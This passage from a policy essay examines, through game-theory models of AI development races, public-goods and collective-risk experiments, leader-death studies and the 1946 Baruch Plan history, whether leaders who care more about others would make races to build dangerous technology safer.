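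Full impartiality removes the conflict of aims, but people may still fail to reach the best outcome. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan imagines two people who each have a button and both want whatever is best overall. If both press, the result is worth 10. If neither presses, it is worth 6, and if only one presses, it is worth 0. When neither presses, each is making the best choice given what the other is doing, because pressing alone would lower the result from 6 to 0. They have settled on the worse of two stable outcomes, although neither is selfish.

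Leaders with *w* = 1 would escape both race games, because one side being careful alone gives a better total (5 or 3 points) than both sides racing (2 points). Regan's problem arises when a partial change is worse than none. For example, two governments might both prefer a new emergency channel to their old one, but if only one switches, they cannot talk at all. Regan's answer is that each person should look for others willing to cooperate and then do their part in the best plan open to the group. That should be easy for two people who can speak to each other, but it is harder if there are many people or if they must decide quickly.

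### Several teams and one prize

The tables have only two players and two choices, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and the team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

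A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the **enmity** between teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If success is worth 1 to the winner's side and nothing to anyone else, *e* is 1 − *w*.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because AI developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win would have been. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain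 and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is 1, abandoning all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
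|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but the goodwill needed for complete safety grows with the number of teams. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, two teams are completely safe if each values the other's success at half its own. With five teams, each must value the others' success at 80 per cent of its own, and with ten, at 90 per cent.

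Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about each other's capability or their own. Suppose everyone knows that the best team is ahead of the second by *∆*. The second team can win only if it is *∆* less safe than the leader. It is willing to do this until the leader's safety has fallen to *∆*/*e*, when winning is no better for it than letting the leader win. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A team that does not know how close the race is has less reason to reduce its safety slightly, because doing so will probably not change the winner. If *µ* is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 face no risk when they know nothing, a 33 per cent risk when each knows its own capability, and a 42 per cent risk when each knows both.

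This is a problem for anyone who hopes to end a race through openness. Inspectors who check what a rival is building may also reveal that the rival is only a month behind. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their figures also suggest that openness is less dangerous between friendlier teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, making private knowledge public cuts the two-team risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

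Later work is more favorable to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager point out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In their model, public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, except in a race where a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory.

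### When the racers are states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that gradually learn more about a risky technology and can wait until they know how to use it safely. Greater hostility between the states never lowers the risk of disaster, but it changes which races are dangerous. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it risks using an unsafe version while behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

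In the same model, making a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states may deploy more powerful versions that they would not have dared to use before. Friendlier states are more prone to this. They had been using milder versions, so safety has to improve more before they stop responding to it by taking more risk.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that rival states should prefer joint restraint to winning a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks), even if they feel no friendliness towards each other. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If this is true, they argue, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to attack the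 data centres first. A system that can defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy. This makes the race a trust dilemma. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, a joint race 1, and racing alone 2 to the racer and 0 to the other. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do so.

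This is a good reply to someone who accepts both assumptions, but it does not show that motives are irrelevant. In another of their examples, an American government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It builds because it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as human extinction, which in Armstrong's terms is an enmity of 1. Suppose that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and leave aside anything the Americans would gain by winning. The American government would then prefer not to build if it thought Chinese dominance less than 44 per cent as bad as extinction. A government that shared the physicist Arthur Compton's view would wait. Considering the small chance that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said that it would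 be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

In the model in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, though, how much a developer minds losing doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It does affect how much trust the assurance game requires. Suppose any new superhuman system has a 20 per cent chance of leading to ruin, and ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good. A developer that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good should wait only if the other developer is at least 44 per cent likely to wait, while 29 per cent is enough for a developer that doesn't mind losing.

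### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

If a country's restraint would not make a disaster less likely, its leader could care enormously about the victims and still have no reason to hold back. Several recent models differ on whether leaders are in this position.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country at the normal pace beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and otherwise a coordination game in which joint restraint is stable. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter,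 accelerating against a slower rival brings an expected gain of 2 before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

If both leaders have some concern, *w*, for the other country, the gap between winning and losing shrinks to (1 − *w*)(*A* − *B*), because a leader who loses places some value on the winner's gain. The harm she counts grows to (1 + *w*)*c*, because it includes harm to both countries. In the example, joint restraint becomes stable once *w* reaches 1/3, so the leaders do not have to care about the other country as much as their own.

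However, a joint race also remains stable for every *w* below 1. If the other country is already accelerating, both countries will suffer *c* whatever the leader does, so she may as well try to win. Her concern for foreigners makes her less eager to win but gives her no reason to hold back. This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. If the second racer added another 1 to *c* in the example, leaders with *w* above 1/3 would hold back even against a racing rival.

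*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether a player waits or deploys. In its equations, the catastrophe has the same effect on every player's payoff either way, so it cancels out. This would mean that the number of deaths could not affect the decision of even a leader who cared about everyone equally. But it is hard to believe that waiting never changes the chance of catastrophe. A country that slows down gives its rival less reason to hurry, and if it still wins, its system will be safer.

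*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the danger comes from whichever state wins, so a state that pauses does reduce it. The model assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that pauses to maximise safety has none. A number *W* between 0 and 1 measures how much better it is to win than to lose. *W* stands in for enmity, although it also covers practical matters such as how quickly the winner could turn its lead into military power. *C* is the harm from losing control, in units of the value of a safe win.

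For two evenly matched states with fairly little uncertainty about who will win, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable when *W* is 1 and *C* is at least 1.6. Until *C* reaches about 8.9, racing together is also stable, so the states need to trust each other to pause. Above that, each should pause even if the other races. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, another possible outcome is what the paper calls Subversion, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard takes the chance to overtake it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The thresholds still follow from the equations, though readers may doubt that any government could estimate *C*.

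Fudenberg and Koh remark that if the profit-seeking firms in their model counted some of society's losses, they could pace themselves more easily and would both always race under fewer conditions. Root's (2026) model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also makes cooperation possible by adding dangers that build up over time. On balance, these models support the view that concern for others helps when a leader's own restraint makes the world safer, but they give much less support to the hope that such concern would stop a race already under way.

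### Good intentions and different judgements

All these leaders agree about the danger and differ only in what they want. The unilateralist's curse, as with the twenty laboratories, arises among well-meaning people who differ only in their judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) assumes that each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and that each person acts if their estimate is positive.

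Suppose the action's true value is −1, so it is harmful, and the errors in actors' estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly think the action beneficial, and take it, 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to 58 per cent with five actors and 82 per cent with ten. Kindness would again make no difference, but better judgement would, since halving the standard deviation reduces the chance for five actors from 58 to 11 per cent.

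In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He thought the discovery threatened mankind and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that he was wrong to speak in 1939. But other scientists may have made the same discovery and kept quiet for the same reason, and only one of them had to change his mind for the secret to get out.

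Giving everybody a veto would not solve this, because it leads to the opposite mistake of blocking good proposals. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and any of five countries can block it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly think it harmful and block it.

The paper suggests three kinds of remedy. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before they act. But this is sometimes too slow, the information itself is sometimes dangerous, and people may still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

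They can also become more cautious on their own. An actor's decision to go ahead matters only if everyone else has decided against it, which suggests that she is the one who has made the mistake. She should therefore act only if the benefit looks large enough to allow for this. In the paper's example, where good and bad actions are equally common, the best rule is to go ahead only when the estimated value is above 0.54 for two actors, or above 1 for four. If all four follow that rule, the chance that any of them takes an action with a true value of −1 falls from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse does not apply to all agents as such. This is true, but few people are modest enough to reason this way about a discovery they are proud of.

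The third remedy is to let the group decide, while each member keeps her own opinion. Even letting the tallest member decide would bring the risk for five actors back down to 16 per cent. A majority vote would reduce it to 3 per cent, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to predict the result and follow it.

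One objection to deferring to the majority is that many of history's heroes ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* admits that its principle might not have improved history, an admission the blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. The paper responds that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a vote could include the public as well as those with access to the secret. It also suggests that scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. That seems plausible for scholars and whistleblowers,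 but it is less reassuring about an action that could kill a large part of humanity, because no number of earlier successes would make up for it.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, each player knows how much the others care, but real leaders have to guess. A leader with *w* = 1/2 in the assurance game would be careful even against a hostile rival, but he may still race because he expects her to. The simpler models also treat concern as a fixed trait, although fear can weaken it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, fear of falling behind explained unsafe choices better than the players' taste for risk did.

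Enmity also depends on more than character. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by sharing discoveries, merging teams into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. The same two leaders could do all of this without becoming better people, and a merger would also reduce the number of teams.

Finally, a leader does not decide a country's policy alone. An American president who gave Chinese citizens two-thirds of the weight of American ones would have to explain this to American voters. Roussel and colleagues concede that their model treats nations as rational actors, when policy comes from many people playing strategic games of their own. Their example is the four-year presidential cycle, which can lead a ruling party to favour short-term policies against the country's long-term interest.

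## What experiments and leader deaths show about replacing leaders

The ideal test of whether better leaders would help would be to replace leaders at random and change nothing else. Researchers have come fairly close by running games in which people, usually students, elect or become leaders. Economists have also studied countries whose leaders happened to die in office. None of these studies involves a dangerous technology, but they show how people behave, which the models can only assume.

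### Electing someone to decide for everyone

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (2011), Hamman, Weber and Woon put 216 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, into groups of nine. In each round, every player had 100 tokens, worth 50 cents in all, and could keep them or put them into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.15 tokens to every member, so it brought the group 1.35 tokens but cost its contributor a net 0.85. Each player finished the round with 135 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 100 if nobody contributed.

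For the first five rounds, each player decided alone how much to contribute, and average contributions fell from about 45 per cent of the tokens to about 15 per cent. Then 16 of the 24 groups began electing one member each round to set everyone's contribution. Voters could see how much each person had given in the first five rounds. The elected leader faced a strong temptation, because making the other eight give everything while giving nothing would leave the leader with 220 tokens and the others with 120 each.

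Contributions in these groups nevertheless jumped, and the average stayed above 85 per cent. In four groups that never held elections, contributions had fallen to about 1 per cent by the twentieth round. Four other groups could chat before each round but could not elect anyone. Their contributions started high but fell to about 13 per cent.

In the first election, 42 per cent of voters chose themselves, but nearly half of the others voted for the person who had given most, and that person won in 10 of the 16 groups. Leaders who made everyone give everything, themselves included, won the next election 93 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for leaders who cheated by exempting only themselves.

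This looks like good evidence for choosing leaders who care more about their own group. But the results for different leaders complicate it:

| Leader's earlier rank as a contributor | Share of the group's tokens that went into the fund | Decisions in which everyone gave everything |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the group | 97% | 78% |
| In between | 95% | 85% |
| Lowest in the group | 70% | 17% |

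The middling contributors did about as well as the most generous ones, although a few rounds earlier they had been letting the fund run down like everybody else. They probably had not become kinder in the meantime. They could now contribute without any risk that the others would not. Even leaders who had been the meanest in their group got 70 per cent of the tokens into the fund, far more than groups had managed by the fifth round without a leader. Hamman and colleagues conclude that picking good leaders mainly meant avoiding the lowest contributors. (The groups chose their own leaders, so the winners may have differed in other ways from members with similar records.)

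Countries have no such leader above them and would have to agree to have one. Even a public-spirited elected leader can do little if too few people agree to follow her. In a second experiment, with 12 more groups, each player chose in every round whether to let an elected leader decide for them. Those who stayed out still shared in the fund. Contributions averaged 11 per cent in groups that could not talk beforehand and 60 per cent in groups that could. Three of the six groups that could talk kept up full contributions in most rounds. The successful groups agreed that the leader would take everyone's tokens if all nine players joined, and nobody's otherwise. In one group only five joined, and the leader set all their contributions to zero.

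### Leading by example

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Who Makes a Good Leader?*, studied a game in which a leader who cannot give orders contributes first to a common fund, and followers then decide what to give. Groups did best under leaders who were inclined to cooperate, partly because these leaders were more optimistic about their followers. Cooperative leaders also gave more than uncooperative leaders who were equally optimistic, so their motives helped too.

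A leader's example matters most at the start. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, had 96 undergraduates play a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. In half the groups, a randomly chosen leader contributed first. All the players guessed what others would give and earned money for accurate guesses. In the first round, the leader's contribution strongly influenced what followers expected of each other and what they gave. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to other followers' past contributions than to the leader's current one. A leader who gave little at first could do little to undo the effect by giving more later.

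This suggests that a well-meaning successor who takes over a distrustful group will struggle. But no group in the experiment received a new leader, and having one might persuade people to start afresh.

### Bargaining on a group's behalf

All these leaders acted within their own group. At a climate summit or an arms negotiation, a leader represents one group against others, and her own people bear the burden of her generosity.

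The standard experiment on this kind of bargaining is the "collective-risk" game from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six students, each representing only themselves, start with €40 and have ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a climate account. Each player can give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Even so, only about half the groups succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

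At that level of risk, joint success is clearly better than joint failure. A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20, but if nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep only €4. So a player should be willing to give as much as €36 if the group would otherwise fail. This leaves a lot of room for hard bargaining. If one player refuses to give anything, the group can still succeed if the other five give €24 each, and the one who refused keeps €40.

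Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) added representatives to the game in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. The players were 630 German students, who played the game three times. In 15 groups of six and 15 groups of eighteen, all players decided for themselves. Another 15 groups of eighteen were divided into six "countries" of three. One member of each country decided how much of the country's €120 to contribute, while the other two watched. The target was €360, so a country's fair share was €60.

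In the first game, a computer picked the representatives at random. Only 33 per cent of their groups reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of the groups of six individuals, and the representatives contributed significantly less. Since they were picked at random, they were presumably no more selfish than the individuals to begin with. Acting for other people seems to have made them less generous to outsiders, as one would expect if they felt a duty to their own side.

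When the countries then voted, the representatives they re-elected after the first game had given less than those they voted out. After the second game, the difference in past contributions was no longer statistically significant, but the winners were more likely than players in general to have promised to give less than their share. Representatives tended to do what they had promised, so voters were not being tricked. About 71 per cent of the votes from players who made selfish promises went to themselves or to other selfish players, and 79 per cent of the votes from players who made fair promises went to fair candidates. Two selfish members were enough for a country to end up with a selfish representative.

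A voter might want such a representative even if she cares about avoiding the disaster. Suppose her country gives €48 instead of its fair share of €60. If the other countries cover the missing €12, she and her two compatriots each keep €24 instead of €20. If they don't, each can expect only €2.40. When the fair share would have been enough to reach the target, giving €48 raises her expected earnings only if the others are at least 82 per cent likely to cover the gap. When her country's choice wouldn't affect whether the group reaches the target, giving less always raises her expected earnings.

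Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they kept giving less than their share, leaving the others to either cover the shortfall or risk their own money. Voters re-elected a selfish representative in 42 cases, and in 34 of them that person was selfish again in the next game. The fair players gave more from one game to the next. By the third game, 10 of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 7 of the 15 groups in which eighteen people decided for themselves, though the difference was not statistically significant.

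The paper's suggestion that extortion may have helped to prevent disaster, compared with less steadfast selfishness, goes beyond the evidence. In 73 of the 135 games, the fair players fully covered the selfish players' shortfall, but this happens whenever a group with selfish members reaches its target. The fair players might have learned to give more anyway. Testing this would have required groups without the selfish players, or with selfish players who gave in.

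Extortion also works badly in some other games. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortioner or a generous player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The extortioners beat everyone they played against but earned less than the generous players, because people were willing to lose money to punish extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, attempted extortion made cooperation break down.

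A hard bargainer in the climate game can give less because anyone else's money can make up the difference. Races to build a dangerous technology may be different, because if one laboratory releases an unsafe system, extra testing by others doesn't make that system safe. When nobody else can make up for a country's carelessness, its people have less reason to want a representative who leaves precautions to others. The climate result is a better guide to problems where every country adds a little to a shared danger.

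Pressure from their own side can also make representatives less generous. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, twelve people formed four teams of three, and each team elected a delegate. Delegation reduced contributions slightly. Messages from teammates reduced them further, because delegates tended to follow the less ambitious of the two suggestions they received.

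Students playing for €40 are a poor substitute for presidents whose decisions can endanger cities. Politicians may also differ from students in how they behave. *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?* found that legislators played such games more cooperatively and more consistently than undergraduates, and that the legislators' lasting personal characteristics explained much of the variation in how they played. The experiments may therefore make representatives look more selfish than they are. But a real representative also has far more to lose by disappointing her supporters than a student does by disappointing people he will never see again. The finding that people give less when they represent others seems more likely to apply to real leaders than the size of that effect.

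### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports an experiment that varied what players knew. Fear of crossing the threshold for disaster made collective action almost certain to succeed when players knew where the threshold was, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

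An example with made-up numbers shows why. Ten countries would each lose 50 in a disaster that they can prevent with a total effort of 150. In this situation, called an assurance game, the last country should do its share of 15 if the other nine have done theirs, because it gives up 15 to avoid losing 50.

Now suppose the effort needed could be anything from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more unit of effort cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 5 to the ten countries together but only 0.5 to the country that makes the effort, so each country stops adding effort. Uncertainty has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the countries want the same things as before and the effort needed still averages 150.

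If the range is only 130 to 170, an extra unit of effort cuts the risk by 2.5 points. That cut is worth 1.25 to the country that makes the effort, so cooperation becomes stable again. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, strongly supported the prediction that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above that level.

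Other experiments had broadly similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Groups did especially badly when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was, which is probably the normal situation with a new technology. Players helped their groups by showing early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people contribute more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists somewhere than when there is none. However, about half of Milinski's original groups failed even though they knew the threshold.

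Concern for other countries could help. In the example with the range from 100 to 200, if a leader gave each foreign country one-eighth as much weight as her own, an extra unit of effort would be worth slightly more to her than it cost, so she would keep adding effort after a leader who cared only about her own people would stop. Better science could have the same effect by narrowing the range, without any change in leaders.

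### When leaders die in office

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell what a leader changed, because countries often replace leaders when something else is going wrong. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They compared each country's economic growth in the few years before and after the leader's death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times.

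Economic growth changed noticeably more around leaders' deaths than at other times. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially where no parties or legislature constrained the ruler. They detected no effect in democracies, although a small one could easily go undetected in a sample of a few dozen deaths.

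Changes in economic growth after leaders die are the best evidence that individual leaders matter, but they reveal little about leaders' intentions. After Mao's death in 1976, his successors eventually abandoned much of his economic policy, and China grew faster. Growth rates don't show whether they cared more about ordinary Chinese people than he did or simply had more accurate beliefs about farming and markets.

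William Easterly and Steven Pennings are more sceptical in *Leader Value Added* (2020). They borrowed methods for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' results, and could distinguish only a small minority of leaders' contributions to growth from chance. Growth varies more under autocrats than under democratic leaders, but Easterly and Pennings attributed much of the difference to causes other than the leaders.

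If leaders differ by 1.5 points, as Jones and Olken estimated, but a country's growth also varies by 5 points from year to year for unrelated reasons, these other causes will typically push average growth over five years up or down by about 2.2 points. If growth is 3 points above normal during a leader's five years in office, the best estimate of her contribution is therefore only about 0.9 points, and she may well have done harm. So leaders could matter a good deal and still be very hard to judge by their records, which would make it hard to improve matters by choosing better ones.

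Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) also looked at political change, comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. In data on attempts since 1875, countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader made no such difference. Some of the gap may come from surviving autocrats cracking down on their opponents, rather than from the benefit of a new leader.

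They found a mixed effect on war. Successful assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, though some evidence suggested they hastened the end of large ones. War is closer than economic growth to the subject of dangerous technology, and these results give little reason to expect that removing a leader will reliably make a country more peaceful.

Growth rates could overstate or understate how much leaders matter in managing powerful technology. A government can change its own economic policy without anyone else's agreement, but it can't end a race without its rival, so a leader may have less influence over a race than over growth. But one person can sometimes order or call off a nuclear attack within minutes, and nobody can change an economy that fast. Leaders' personalities may matter more in a crisis than growth rates suggest.

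### Whom a leader has to please

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, offers an explanation for the difference between autocracies and democracies. The book calls everyone with a say in choosing the leader the "selectorate", and the supporters she needs to stay in power the "winning coalition". A leader keeps the coalition's support with private rewards, such as jobs and contracts, which go only to its members, and with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone.

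Suppose a government has 1,000 to spend. It can divide the money among the leader's coalition, meaning the supporters she needs to stay in office, or build a flood barrier worth 5 to every citizen. If she needs ten supporters, she can pay them 100 each, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a thousand, she can pay them only 1 each, and they will prefer the barrier. At 200 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. A selfish leader with a large coalition will therefore build the barrier, while a kind leader who builds it with a small coalition risks losing office to a rival who promises to share out the money.

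The kind leader still has some freedom, because her ten supporters must also worry whether a challenger would keep them on. If a hundred thousand other people could take their places, each supporter has little chance of a place in the next coalition. She can therefore keep them loyal for much less than 100 each and spend the rest as she likes. Some rulers put this money in a foreign bank account, and others spend it on public projects. This may be why the death of an autocrat changes more than the death of a democratic leader. But the theory gives no reason to expect that the people who reach such positions will be kind.

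The leader of one group in Hamman's experiment worked out this logic and proposed in the chat that five members give nothing and the other four give everything, so that the five could keep winning elections by 5 votes to 4. This raised each of the five from 135 tokens to 160 and cut each of the other four to 60. Four people agreed, and the arrangement lasted for several rounds. It broke down once, when the leader got angry that one of the five hadn't voted for the plan's author and made that member contribute. A leader who wanted to treat all nine fairly could not have offered the five as much. But across all the groups with elected leaders, only 3 per cent of decisions took this form, and 73 per cent had everyone give everything. So people in small groups are often fairer than selectorate theory suggests.

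Where the theory predicts good government, it does so only for the leader's own people. A democratic leader with a large coalition has to provide clean water and security at home, but foreigners are outside her selectorate. In Milinski's game, a representative who gave €72 to help a poorer country would leave her own members with €16 each. A rival could promise to give €60, the fair amount, leave them with €20 each, and win by two votes to one. Companies have coalitions too. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave.

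## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries would accept international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it tested its own bomb. Several of the people who designed the offer sincerely wanted to prevent an arms race, but their good intentions were not enough to secure an agreement.

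### Bohr's appeals

In 1944, before anyone had a working bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May and President Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and proposed a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that he did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

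Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression. He had, but mainly as a possible security risk. (Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces and preferred to raise his objections later with confidants.)

Serious planning began only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, partly because so few officials had known about the bomb. In December Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a proposal to bring to it.

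### An owner for everything dangerous

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft the plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, and three business executives. They began with very different views but agreed unanimously after about seven weeks. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

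The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection but decided that inspection could not be the main safeguard. Much of the process for making power-station fuel is the same as for making bomb explosive. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors could also hardly search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

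The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because a government running a plant that could make bomb material would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would have most of them if the agreement collapsed.

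The plan had a technical weakness because "denaturing" reactor fuel never worked as the consultants had hoped. They hoped that adding another isotope would make the fuel useless for bombs unless someone went to great trouble to remove it, so that countries could safely run their own power stations. Other scientists soon objected, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release from April, announced that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had called experts together to review the idea. Even governments that cooperated perfectly would have had to discover that denaturing fell short and then put more of their power industry under the Authority.

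### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives approved of him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He changed its proposals to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry and to add penalties for violations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment.

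*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), an address to the Commission on 14 June, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such punishment, so Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters. He thought punishment had to be fast because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

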